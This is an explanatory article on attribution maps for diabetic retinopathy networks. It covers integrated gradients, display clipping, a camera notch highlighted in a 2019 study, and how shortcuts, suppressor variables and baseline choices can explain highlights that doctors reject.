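# When a diagnostic model highlights regions doctors consider irrelevant: model flaw or undiscovered sign?

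## What did the 2019 eye study show, and what did it leave open?

An attribution map shows which parts of an image influenced a neural network's prediction. Researchers make these maps for networks that diagnose disease from scans and photographs, so that doctors can evaluate the predictions and developers can find faults. Sometimes a map marks a region that an expert considers irrelevant to the diagnosis (a rejected highlight). The network may be relying on an artifact of how the images were collected, or it may have picked up a sign of disease that doctors have not learned to use. The map may also misrepresent what influenced the prediction, or the expert may be wrong about the disease.

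In 2019, researchers at Google and its sister company Verily published a paper on how to display attribution maps. One map, from eye screening, highlighted a notch, a small mark that the camera leaves at the edge of some retinal photographs. The researchers treated the highlight as a fault in the model or its data and guessed at the cause, although they had just written that a highlight that looks irrelevant to an expert might be a real diagnostic feature. They reported no test of either explanation.

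### Diabetic retinopathy and the fundus photograph

Diabetic retinopathy is damage from diabetes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *Deep learning for automated detection of neovascular leakage on ultra-widefield fluorescein angiography* (Zhao, Bommakanti and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. Screening programmes look for it in fundus photographs, which are taken through the pupil and show the retina as a bright disc on a black background. Two landmarks on the disc are the optic nerve, a pale spot toward one side, and the macula, a small dark area near the centre that provides sharp vision.

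Graders search the disc for lesions. Microaneurysms are tiny bulges in the capillary walls and look like dark red dots. Haemorrhages are bleeds into the retina, usually larger and less regular. Exudates are yellowish deposits that leaking vessels leave behind. In advanced disease, fragile new vessels grow that need prompt treatment with a laser or injections into the eye.

The International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale sorts these findings into five grades. *Automatic Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Retinal Fundus Photographs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) lists them as no apparent retinopathy; mild, moderate and severe non-proliferative retinopathy; and proliferative retinopathy, the stage with new vessels. The step from mild to moderate matters most for screening, because at that point most guidelines replace the yearly check with a repeat examination after six months.

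### The network behind the map

The 2019 paper used a network that Gulshan, Peng and colleagues described in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016). They gathered 128,175 fundus photographs from EyePACS, an American screening network, and from three eye hospitals in India. Fifty-four ophthalmologists and final-year trainees graded the photographs, giving each one three to seven grades. A training program then went through the whole set many times, comparing the network's output for each photograph with the doctors' grade and slightly adjusting the network's 22 million parameters to reduce the error.

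The network received only images and their grades. Nobody specified what a microaneurysm looks like or where to search for one. Anything in the photograph that correlated with the grades could therefore help reduce the error, whether on the retina or on the rim.

The model was very accurate by the standard of the day. The team tested it on "referable" disease, meaning moderate or worse retinopathy or swelling of the macula, and used the majority decision of seven or eight ophthalmologists as the correct answer (the reference standard). The model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, was 0.991 on 8,788 photographs from EyePACS and 0.990 on 1,745 from Messidor-2, a French collection.

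Gulshan and colleagues said they did not know how the network reached its results. They thought it might have used "features previously unknown to or ignored by humans". They also worried about anomalies in how clinics acquire images, and had used images from hundreds of clinics and a range of cameras to lower that risk. Both explanations for an odd highlight, an undiscovered sign and an artifact of how the images were taken, were therefore in print three years before the notch.

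One of their results bears on the notch, although they did not present it that way. All the Messidor-2 photographs came from a single camera model, the Topcon TRC NW6, at three hospitals. If the network relied heavily on a camera's mark to separate sick eyes from healthy ones, it should have done worse on these photographs, since the mark would presumably vary little among them. The AUC barely changed, so the network's success at finding referable disease is unlikely to rest mainly on such marks. The notch could still raise or lower the score of a single photograph, or affect the finer decision between moderate and severe disease, without noticeably changing that AUC.

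### How integrated gradients scores a pixel

Attribution means dividing a prediction score among the parts of the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines this formally. The network is a function *F* that turns the pixel values *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) into a score between 0 and 1. The baseline *x′* is a reference image that represents the absence of any signal, usually an all-black image. An attribution is a list of *n* numbers, one for each pixel, giving that pixel's contribution to the score relative to the baseline.

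An obvious way to get such numbers is to take the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. This fails when the score has levelled off. Suppose the score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a pixel goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At a pixel value of 2 the gradient is zero, and the pixel gets no credit, although it accounts for the whole score. Integrated gradients avoids this by measuring the sensitivity all the way from the baseline to the real image:

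$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here α runs from 0 (the black image) to 1 (the actual photograph), and the values between give dimmed copies of the photograph. The integral is the network's average sensitivity to pixel *i* over those copies. The factor in front is the difference between the pixel's value in the photograph and its baseline value. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 copies.

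For example, a network with two pixels might use the smaller value as its score, *F* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂). On the path from a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (1, 3), the first pixel is smaller at every point after the baseline, such as (0.5, 1.5) at the halfway mark. The score therefore has a sensitivity of 1 to the first pixel and 0 to the second. The first pixel gets (1 − 0) × 1 = 1 and the second gets (3 − 0) × 0 = 0.

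The two attributions add up to 1, the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. Integrated gradients has this property in general, and the three authors call it completeness. It meant they could state that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one prediction score in a chemistry network. The attributions still depend on the method, though. Shapley and Shubik's method from economics gives each of the two pixels one half, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan concede that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective.

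They also ran the method on the retinopathy network. In the photograph they show, the attributions fall on a few spots that appear to be lesions, with positive scores around the edge of each one and negative scores inside it. They marked the visible lesions and found that the attributions fell on them. This is a good sign for the network, but the evidence comes from one photograph.

### From scores to a picture

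Doctors see these numbers only as a picture, and *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) examined how to draw it. The paper started with the simplest method, which gives the pixel with the largest score the full brightness of 255 and scales the others in proportion. This method turned out to hide nearly everything, because a handful of pixels have enormous scores while most of the total is spread across many pixels with small ones.

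The running example was a photograph of a fireboat. The simple map shows roughly the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which hold 7.7% of the attribution. Reaching 75% means including pixels with about a twenty-fifth of the largest score, which the map draws at a brightness of around 10 out of 255, so they look black. Over 63 images, covering 80% of the attribution took about 150,000 pixels out of a million.

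Clipping fixes this by treating every score above a chosen percentile as equal to the score at that percentile. Clipping the fireboat at the 99th percentile reduces the ratio from 25 to 5 and raises the black pixels to a brightness of about 50, which makes them visible. However, the top 1% of pixels then all look the same.

For the retinal photographs, the researchers clipped the scores more heavily, at the 95th percentile, and also cut off the range below the 30th. They describe the lower cut in one place as raising the low scores to the 30th-percentile value and in another as setting them to zero. Either way, the bottom 30% of pixels no longer differ from one another. The top 5% all appear at full brightness. In an image of a million pixels, that is 50,000 pixels, compared with the roughly 500 that the simple map shows.

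Clipping affects which highlights a doctor can see and reject. A patch with scores around the 90th percentile is invisible in the unclipped map but clearly visible in the clipped one, even though the network and the attributions are the same in both. Clipping also gives all scores at or above the upper threshold the same brightness, so a region that just reaches the 96th percentile looks as important as the worst haemorrhage in the eye.

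### What the doctors preferred

Sundararajan and colleagues recruited five board-certified ophthalmologists to test whether clipping helped. Two of the five assessed each image. Each doctor first graded the photograph alone, then saw two versions of its attribution map side by side, in random order, and chose the one that better supported the evaluation. The doctor could also tick reasons for the choice, including that one map "highlighted irrelevant features" or "missed important features".

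The first comparison tested unclipped maps against clipped ones on 87 images. The doctors preferred the unclipped map about two to one. The unclipped map more often missed important features, while the clipped map more often highlighted irrelevant ones. When doctors preferred the clipped map, it was usually because the unclipped one had missed something. The study concluded that its clipping had probably been too aggressive and suggested a slider to let users adjust it.

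The second comparison used 51 images to compare the clipped map with an outline version. To make the outlines, a program fills small holes in the highlighted area, removes stray specks, groups what remains into connected patches, keeps the patches with the most attribution and draws only their borders. Doctors preferred the outlines, again about two to one, even though the outlines missed features more often. In 31 of the 36 cases where a doctor did not prefer the outline, a missed feature was among the reasons.

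The data are limited. Only five people supplied the assessments, but the analysis treated each assessment as an independent observation. The study measured preference, not accuracy, so it cannot show whether any of the maps improved diagnosis. The researchers chose retinopathy because doctors can readily identify all the relevant pathology in it, which they hoped would reduce the chance of confirmation bias.

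Both maps in each pair displayed the same attribution numbers from the same network, so the extra "irrelevant features" in the clipped maps came entirely from the display. How often doctors reject a highlight therefore depends partly on where someone set the display threshold, and the rejection rate does not measure how often the network relies on the wrong features.

In a parenthetical remark, the researchers suggested that when an expert finds a highlight irrelevant, the model may be deficient, or it may have learned a diagnostic feature that humans have not learned to use. They thought these objections might merit further exploration. Their own experiment could not explore them further because the doctors ticked a box about a whole map and did not mark regions. The paper therefore reports how often the doctors complained, but not what they objected to.

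The authors warn that a display showing only what experts already consider important would encourage confirmation bias and suppress cases where the model and human reason differently. But they judged the maps by the experts' preferences, and the experts preferred maps with fewer surprises. A designer who followed those preferences would turn the clipping down or switch to outlines that drop small specks. Either choice could remove the highlights that might expose a fault or a new sign.

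### The notch

The notch appears in the paper's conclusion, which turns from helping doctors to helping developers debug a model. The conclusion refers back to an earlier clipped map of a photograph that the text describes as severe non-proliferative retinopathy and the caption as proliferative. The unclipped map of this eye missed many microaneurysms and haemorrhages, and only faintly showed some abnormal small vessels that were important for the grade. The clipped map showed these features more clearly, but it also highlighted the notch. Both ophthalmologists who assessed the image preferred the clipped map.

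Sundararajan and colleagues observe that the notch is not a pathology of diabetic retinopathy. They guess that "perhaps" some makes of camera were used mostly for certain types of case, and the model picked up the notch as a predictive feature. They call this "obviously not desirable" and count its discovery as a success for their display, which had revealed a problem in the data or the model.

The guess is reasonable, because the make of camera can go along with the kind of patient. *Detecting hidden signs of diabetes in external eye photographs* (2020) lists cameras from five manufacturers at EyePACS clinics but only Topcon models at the sites of a screening programme for American veterans. But the 2019 study reported nothing to support the guess for its own data. It gave no count of notched photographs by grade and no breakdown of grades by camera, and it did not rerun the network with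 the notch erased. It also did not add up the attributions inside the notch, which completeness would have allowed. That sum would have shown whether the notch supplied a tenth of the score or a thousandth, which a clipped map cannot show.

The two ophthalmologists explained why they liked the clipped map, but the authors do not mention whether either of them noticed the notch or objected to it. The authors themselves ruled it out as pathology. They are surely right that the notch is not a lesion, since the camera makes it, but that does not settle what the network gains from it.

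Most of what else is known about the notch comes from a 2015 competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Entrants graded retinopathy in photographs from EyePACS, the network that had also supplied part of Gulshan's data. Academic Torrents' *Kaggle Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Training Dataset (DRD)* (2019) reproduces the organisers' description of the 35,126 training images, which came from different models and types of camera. Some show the retina as it lies in the eye, with the macula on the left and the optic nerve on the right for a right eye. Others show it inverted, as a doctor sees it through a hand-held lens.

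The organisers gave two ways to tell whether an image is inverted. It is inverted if the macula sits slightly higher than the midline through the optic nerve. Also, an image with a square, triangular or circular notch at its side is not inverted, and one without a notch is.

At least in that collection, the notch shows which way up the picture is and probably narrows down the type of camera. A diagnostic model might therefore use the notch for reasons unrelated to which cameras photographed the sicker patients. The organisers did not state which camera models leave a notch. They also did not state whether notched photographs show disease more often than others, which we would need to know to test the 2019 guess.

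Entrants could keep such marks out of their models simply by cropping the photographs. According to TensorFlow's catalogue of datasets, the winner cropped every photograph to 90% of the eye's radius, which would remove the rim and most of the camera marks there. Cropping does not remove marks closer to the centre. *Detecting diabetic retinopathy in eye images* (2015), written by the entrant who finished fifth, reports that camera artefacts were fairly common. Some were tiny black dots the size of a microaneurysm, and it was very hard to tell the two apart without the photograph of the patient's other eye. If an attribution map highlighted one of those dots, a doctor would most likely take it for a lesion and approve the highlight.

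## What can it mean when a model relies on a region that doctors call irrelevant?

When a model highlights a region that doctors consider irrelevant, there are explanations besides a deficient model or an undiscovered diagnostic feature. In the 2019 paper's introduction, Sundararajan and colleagues list three reasons why a person may struggle to understand a map. The model may reason differently from the person, the attribution method may distort what the model does, or the display may distort the attribution numbers. Only the first concerns the model itself, and a model can reason differently from a doctor in several ways, most of which are neither a plain fault nor a discovery.

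### The map may misreport the model

*Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) compares several attribution maps of one retinopathy model. One of its photographs shows an eye with moderate retinopathy and an overexposed bright spot on the optic disc, the visible end of the optic nerve. Integrated gradients with random images as the baseline marks the exudates, a type of lesion, but also the bright spot. A variant that uses blurred copies of the photograph marks the lesions but not the spot. A doctor who saw only the first map might reject the highlighted spot as irrelevant and suspect the model, although the second map would give no reason to.

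Models can respond to camera artifacts, so knowing that the spot is an artifact is not enough to tell which map is right about this model. Yet the paper treats the random-baseline map's highlight on the spot as a mistake for that reason.

With the usual black baseline, which Sundararajan and colleagues used for their retinopathy network, a pixel that is black in the photograph gets zero attribution, however strongly the network responds to it, because it doesn't differ from the baseline. Suppose the notch is a lit tab that sticks out into the black border, and a network has learned that a missing notch means a healthier patient. The network relies on the notch whether it is present or missing, but the map can show this only when it is present, because otherwise the pixels there are black.

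A different problem arises when two cues always occur together. Shapley values, a family of attribution methods from game theory, credit each feature with its average contribution across every order of adding the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes an interventional version, which measures how forcing a feature to its baseline value would change the prediction, from a conditional version, which measures how observing the feature changes the expected prediction.

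The interventional and conditional versions can disagree about whether a notch matters. Suppose a camera leaves a notch on its pictures and also tints them yellow, and a model's score depends only on the tint: 1 for tinted pictures and 0 otherwise. If 40% of the pictures are tinted, the average score is 0.4, so a tinted picture has 0.6 of extra score to divide between the notch and the tint. The interventional version assigns all 0.6 to the tint, since changing the notch alone does nothing. The conditional version assigns 0.3 to each, because anyone who sees the notch can infer the score, so its map would highlight the notch even though the model doesn't use it.

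Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that which version is better depends on the application. Integrated gradients is true to the model, because it gives zero to any input that the network's function does not depend on. The notch highlighted in 2019 therefore means that the score responded to those pixels somewhere on the path from the black image to the photograph. That path runs through dimmed copies that no clinic would produce, so the response to real photographs could be weaker than the map suggests.

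### A shortcut through a confounder

Suppose the map is right and the network uses the notch because camera make correlates with the kind of case, as the 2019 paper suggested. The invented numbers below show how much such a correlation could help a model.

| | Notch | Images | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera A | Yes | 4,000 | 1,600 (40%) | 2,400 |
| Camera B | No | 6,000 | 600 (10%) | 5,400 |

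A rule that labels every notched photograph as diseased uses no information from the retina. It still correctly identifies 1,600 of the 2,200 diseased eyes, a sensitivity of 72.7%, and 5,400 of the 7,800 healthy eyes, a specificity of 69.2%. For a yes-or-no cue, the AUC is the average of these two figures, here 0.71.

The rule does no better than chance on photographs from a single camera. Every photograph from camera A has a notch and none from camera B does, so the notch cannot separate diseased eyes from healthy ones within either set, and the AUC is 0.5. The AUC is also 0.5 at any clinic where both cameras see the same mix of cases, because the notch is then equally common among diseased and healthy eyes. A cue that behaves like this is a shortcut. The confounder is whatever brought the sicker patients to camera A, such as the clinic where that camera is used.

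A real network would combine the notch with other evidence, which makes the damage harder to notice. For example, a faint dark dot might be three times as common in diseased eyes as in healthy ones, whichever camera took the picture. Among camera A's patients, the dot raises the odds of disease from 40 to 60 up to 120 to 60, a probability of 67%. Among camera B's patients, it raises them from 10 to 90 up to 30 to 90, or 25%. Both answers are correct for the data the network learned from. But if the network is then used at a clinic where 22% of patients have the disease regardless of camera, the right answer for anyone with the dot is 46%. The network still gives 67% for patients photographed with camera A and 25% for those photographed with camera B.

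"Model flaw" is a slightly misleading name for this. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), which examines dataset bias in medical imaging, points out that even a model with no error on its training data would reproduce a bias in those data. The network in the example made the best possible use of its photographs. The fault lies in how people collected the photographs, so better training on them would not remove it.

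Causal diagrams make such assumptions explicit. An arrow means that one thing influences another, and the 2019 guess looks like this:

notch ← camera ← clinic → disease → lesions → grade

Neither the notch nor the disease causes the other. They are correlated only because the clinic influences both, through the equipment it buys and the patients it receives.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives a simple test for the direction of causation between image and label. The image is a cause of the label if digitally editing the image before labelling could have changed the label. Ophthalmologists grade retinopathy by eye, so erasing a haemorrhage could change the grade, but erasing the notch presumably would not. If the notch predicts the grade anyway, the two must be connected through something else, such as the clinic.

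A camera can be linked to the label even if its patients are no sicker. *No Fair Lunch* describes three ways a patient attribute can become linked to the label, and they also apply to cameras. In a prevalence disparity, one group has more disease, as in the example with cameras A and B. In an annotation disparity, the quality of the labels or the labelling policy differs between groups. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) gives the example of labels that a language model extracts from radiology reports, where label quality varies with the language of the report. The retinal equivalent would be a sharper camera whose images let graders find more microaneurysms. The camera's notch would then predict a higher grade even if its patients were no sicker than others.

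In a presentation disparity, the disease looks different in different groups. A haemorrhage might appear darker through one camera than through another. A network that can identify the camera from the notch can allow for this difference, so using the notch may improve its diagnoses.

### A suppressor variable

An input can improve a prediction without carrying any information about the disease. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call it a suppressor variable, and they mention lighting as a possible suppressor in images. The arithmetic is easy to follow in a model with two inputs, adapted here from their examples. Let *x*₁ be the brightness of a patch of retina where bright exudates may form, and *x*₂ the brightness of a patch near the rim where they do not:

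*x*₁ = lesion signal + camera brightness

*x*₂ = camera brightness

The lesion signal is 1 in a diseased eye and 0 in a healthy one, and the camera's brightness varies from picture to picture independently of disease. The input *x*₁ is the lesion signal plus the brightness, and *x*₂ is the brightness alone. A high *x*₁ is an unreliable sign of disease because it may come from exudates or just a strong flash, and *x*₂ by itself doesn't indicate disease at all. But the model *F* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ recovers the lesion signal exactly.

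A diseased eye with *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = 2 has a score of 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the retinal patch (3 − 0) × 1 = +3 and the rim patch (2 − 0) × (−1) = −2. A map would mark the rim patch strongly, and an ophthalmologist would correctly say that the patch contains no sign of retinopathy. A healthy eye under the same flash has *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 2, a score of 0, and attributions of +2 and −2. The rim patch gets −2 in both eyes because its attribution depends on the flash and not on the disease.

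The doctor's objection to the highlight is sound, but it does not show that the model is defective. Without the rim patch, the model could not tell exudates from a strong flash, so its accuracy would fall. A test that deletes highlighted regions and measures the drop in accuracy would therefore count the patch as important, as Haufe and colleagues point out.

The diagram for this case differs from that of the confounder:

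disease → *x*₁ ← camera brightness → *x*₂

Brightness and disease are independent, but both influence *x*₁. Once the model has *x*₁, each provides information about the other. For example, if the retinal patch measures 3 and the flash accounts for 2, the remaining 1 must come from the lesion.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out a more general case, in which both inputs contain random noise and the two noises are only partly correlated. The first input also contains the disease signal. If *c* is the correlation and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the noise, the best linear model has weights in the ratio

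$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

The suppressor gets no weight when the correlation is zero, but when the correlation is 0.9 and the noise is 2.5 times as large in the first input as in the suppressor, it gets 2.25 times the weight of the first input, the only one that contains information about the disease. Looking only at the brightest highlights therefore does not rule out suppressors.

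Wilming and colleagues derived what various attribution methods would output in this setting. Integrated gradients and several other popular methods, including the usual form of Shapley values, assign importance to the suppressor. A few methods assign it exactly zero because they also account for how the inputs vary together in the training data. One of them, Pattern, measures how each input varies with the model's output. In the exudate example, the output equals the lesion signal, which is unrelated to the camera's brightness, so Pattern assigns zero importance to the rim patch.

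These are small linear models, unlike a network for fundus photographs. Wilming and colleagues also expect that real suppressors will rarely be perfectly independent of the target. The strength of the flash could easily vary by clinic, and the rim patch would then be partly a suppressor and partly a shortcut. Still, the examples show that even the best possible model can highlight a region that looks useless. Haufe and colleagues question what it means for a model to "use" a feature at all. If the flash gets stronger, both patches brighten and the score stays the same, so the model needs the rim patch to cancel out the effect of the lighting.

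A notch could help in a similar way if it identifies the camera, and therefore the colours and contrast to expect. It can also show which way up the picture is, as in the Kaggle collection that Academic Torrents describes. A network could in principle use this to work out where the macula should lie and look for swelling there, though the notch may add little because the macula and optic nerve are usually visible anyway. Orientation has no connection with how sick the patient is, so a network that used the notch only to orient the picture would not be taking a shortcut.

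### A patient trait that goes with the disease

A highlighted region may also show something real about the patient other than the disease, such as age. Suppose the vessels in a patch of retina change with age, and older patients in the training data have retinopathy more often. A network could estimate age from the vessels and raise the retinopathy score for older patients. An ophthalmologist looking for lesions in the patch would find none and reject the highlight.

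In the diagram, age takes the place of the clinic, with one arrow to the vessels and another to the disease, so age is also a confounder. But ageing changes the vessels at every clinic, whereas the link between a notch and disease may vanish when a clinic replaces its camera. The vessels would still mislead the model where age and retinopathy are related differently, for example at a clinic for young people who have had diabetes since childhood.

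Whether this counts as a flaw depends on the purpose of the score. Information about age may be useful in a programme meant to identify who is likely to have retinopathy. A doctor who already knows the patient's age, and takes the score as a report on lesions, will count age twice. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* argues that every method for measuring or reducing bias must make assumptions about which causal pathways to keep, and that some of these are ethical assumptions. In one of its examples, race is correlated with disease because of unequal access to healthcare, a pathway the paper marks as unfair. A network that used this pathway could be just as accurate on its training data as one that used age.

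Even when a highlight does reflect age, the model may not be treating age as a risk factor. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that depends on blood pressure and is unrelated to age. Baseline blood pressure varies with age, so the best model uses age to correct for that baseline. Age is then a suppressor, a variable that helps the model judge blood pressure without itself predicting the disease.

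### A sign the expert missed, or one nobody has described

Sometimes the region contains an ordinary lesion, such as a microaneurysm, that the doctor overlooked. Several doctors graded each training photograph for the network behind the 2019 map, so the network could have learned from lesions that one doctor would miss. A second look at the photograph may be enough to find out.

The most exciting possibility is that the region contains a real sign missing from the textbooks. Haufe and colleagues accept that a model may, in principle, use a complex pattern that humans do not yet know, and that an expert may then reject a correct explanation. A patch of retina could contain such a sign, though the notch itself could not be one.

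A network's chance of finding such a sign depends on where its labels came from. Castro and colleagues note that a model trained on radiologists' hand-drawn outlines of brain tumours learns to replicate the radiologists' procedure, not the true anatomy. Retinopathy grades have the same limitation. If a subtle vessel change tends to accompany microaneurysms, a network can learn it from the grades, because the graders saw the microaneurysms. If the change appears years before any visible lesion, the graders labelled those eyes healthy, and training penalises the network for giving them a high score. A network trained on grades from photographs is therefore more likely to learn signs that accompany known lesions than signs that precede them.

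Other labels leave more room for discovery. Castro and colleagues contrast visual labels with a biopsy result for a suspicious skin lesion. The disease causes both the skin's appearance and the biopsy result, and editing the photograph would not change that result. A feature that no dermatologist has noticed could therefore predict the label. These data have their own bias, because doctors order a biopsy only when a lesion already looks suspicious to them.

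### Three claims that a highlight can run together

Saying that a model relies on a region can suggest three different claims. The first is that the model uses the region, meaning that changing those pixels would change the score. The second is that the region predicts the label, meaning that its appearance correlates with the label in some set of photographs. The third is that the region reflects the disease, meaning that the disease, or the process behind it, produces what is visible there. The first claim is about the model, the second is about a dataset, and the third is about the patient's body, so each can be true when another is false.

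| Reading | Model uses the region | Region predicts the label | Region reflects the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading map | No, or less than the map suggests | Open | Open |
| Shortcut through a confounder | Yes | Yes, but only under similar data collection | No |
| Suppressor variable | Yes | Not by itself | No |
| Patient trait | Yes | Yes, where the trait goes with the disease | No, it reflects the trait |
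| Overlooked known sign | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Undescribed sign | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bottom two rows are identical because the cases they describe differ only in what doctors know. More than one row can also apply to the same region. For example, a notch might indicate both the patient mix and the camera's colours, so removing it would fix one problem and create another.

An attribution map is evidence, at most, that the model uses a region. We could infer that the region also predicts the target only if the attribution method had what Haufe and colleagues call the statistical association property, meaning that every feature it gives a non-zero score is associated with the target. The exudate example shows that integrated gradients lacks this property. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines importance so that a feature can be important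 only if it is statistically dependent on the target. By that definition the rim patch is unimportant, even if the model relies on it heavily.

One way to summarize a model is to average its score over all photographs that share a feature, leaving everything else as it naturally occurs. For the rim patch, this average is the same for bright and dim pictures, since both contain equally many diseased eyes. For the invented cameras, an accurate model would average 0.40 over notched photographs and 0.10 over the others. These averages match the disease rates and show that the notch predicts the label, but not why it does. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) recommend such averages for learning about the world from a model, but stress that, without further assumptions, the results reveal only associations.

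Freiesleben and colleagues blame much of the confusion on a failure to separate auditing a model from learning from it. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against knowledge from elsewhere, while a scientist trusts it, ideally after several rounds of auditing. The 2019 paper takes the auditor's view when it objects to the notch, and it can object because the notch is known not to be a pathology. It takes the scientist's view when it allows that a rejected highlight might be a new sign. For an unfamiliar patch of retina, the auditor has no such knowledge to check the model against, and the scientist does not yet have a reason to trust it.

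## Does a highlight show what the model really uses?

A highlight that doctors consider irrelevant can reveal a shortcut or a new sign only if the model uses the highlighted pixels. A map is faithful if the pixels it marks are the ones that drive the model's score. Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained network uses, and a map that looks sensible may still mark the wrong ones.

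### How the baseline changes the map

With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives no credit to black pixels and little to dark ones. This matters for retinopathy because microaneurysms and haemorrhages are darker than the retina around them.

Suppose a model looks for dark spots, and its score is the average darkness of two pixels, *F* = 1 − (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, where 0 is black and 1 is white. One pixel lies in a lesion and has a value of 0.1. The other lies in healthy retina and has a value of 0.9. The score is 0.5, and the lesion pixel supplies 0.45 of it. The attributions depend heavily on the baseline:

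| Baseline | Lesion pixel | Healthy pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.05 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| White | +0.45 | +0.05 | +0.50 |
| Average of the two | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |

The arithmetic is right in every row. This model gives an all-black image a score of 1, so the healthy pixel accounts for most of the drop in score when black is the baseline. But a doctor looking at the black-baseline map would see a strong highlight on healthy retina and almost nothing on the lesion.

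Averaging the black and white baselines is one common remedy. Starting from an image of random noise is another, but *Attribution in Scale and Space* points out a drawback. A photograph mixed with noise can contain spots and edges that the photograph itself does not, and the network's response to them can end up in the map. The paper's own method, Blur Integrated Gradients or Blur IG, starts from a completely blurred photograph and gradually sharpens it:

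$$\mathrm{BlurIG}(x,y)=\int_{\infty}^{0}\frac{\partial F(L)}{\partial L(x,y,\alpha)}\,\frac{\partial L(x,y,\alpha)}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Here *L* is the photograph after a blur of strength α. A pixel gets credit if its value changes as the picture sharpens and the network's output responds to that change. A black pixel beside a bright one can therefore get credit, which is impossible with a black baseline. The paper uses Gaussian blur because it weakens the features of a picture without creating new ones. No other filter that treats all directions and scales alike has this property.

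### Was the highlight on the optic disc a mistake?

The Blur IG variant did not highlight the overexposed spot on the optic disc. The noise-baseline map did, and the paper calls that a misattribution. Its argument about noise gives a general reason to distrust such maps, but it doesn't show that noise caused this highlight.

The paper also compared the maps from several methods with lesion outlines on 141 retinal photographs. The results hardly favour Blur IG over the noise baseline. Blur IG separated lesion pixels from the rest with an AUC of 0.831, against 0.827 for the noise baseline. On the F1 score, which combines how much of the lesions a map covers with how much of the map lies on lesions, the noise baseline did better, at 0.344 against 0.293. The outlines show where the lesions are, so this comparison also depends on where clinicians expect the model to look.

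The same paper checked the highlights more thoroughly for a photograph of an eggnog container. Blur IG marked the label, while two other methods marked the top of the container. The researchers accepted that the top might be enough for the network to recognise eggnog, but they found that the network classified similar containers without the label as water jugs, which suggests that it needed the label. They report no comparable test for the retina, such as darkening the bright spot and scoring the photograph again.

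The paper also notes that integrated gradients tends to favour colour and Blur IG tends to favour shape. An overexposed spot stands out mainly by its brightness, so the two maps might differ there even if the network does respond to the spot. Both methods are complete, but they start from different images, so their maps can disagree without a calculation error in either. The disagreement therefore doesn't settle whether this network used the spot.

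### Scrambling the network

If a map describes what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that knowledge. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients changed, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from one of the network's later layers. Maps from Guided Backprop, which passes only positive signals back through the network, barely changed when they randomised the layers nearest the output. Integrated gradients still showed a recognisable outline of the object, although the randomised network could no longer identify anything.

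Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in a note the same year. They traced the result to two choices in the analysis, which had ignored the sign of each attribution and included pixels that get zero attribution from any network because they match the baseline. After correcting for both, they found no correlation between the trained network's attributions and the random network's. They also said that how viewers interpret the pictures needed more work. Their correction answers the numerical objection better than the visual one, since someone who sees only the size of each attribution may still see the same outline for both networks.

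### A watermark that the researchers planted

Testing a map is easier when researchers have planted the cue themselves. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) starts from a well-known 2019 case in which a map for a network that distinguished horses from cars highlighted a photographer's watermark. The case became an example of a map exposing a shortcut because the watermark was more common in one class, but a method that highlights every watermark, whether or not the network used it, would have produced the same map.

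Clark and colleagues took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a pale, translucent logo over part of the image. In the balanced version, half of the dog pictures and half of the cat pictures had the logo. The last version had no logos. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five random divisions of the data and five random starting points.

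The confounded networks had learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on confounded test pictures, 0.86 on pictures without watermarks, and 0.79 on balanced ones, where the watermark misled them. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on all three.

The team then made maps of the same test pictures with and without the watermark, using integrated gradients and four other methods. They divided the average size of the attributions in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture, so a value of 2 means twice the average. The ranges below cover cats and dogs for integrated gradients and, for comparison, a simple edge-detection filter that uses no trained network.

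| Source of the map | With watermark | Same pictures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded networks | 1.80–1.89 | 1.11 |
| Balanced networks | 1.64–1.72 | 1.03–1.04 |
| Networks trained without watermarks | 2.31–2.44 | 1.17–1.20 |
| Edge-detection filter | 1.58–1.79 | 1.05–1.07 |

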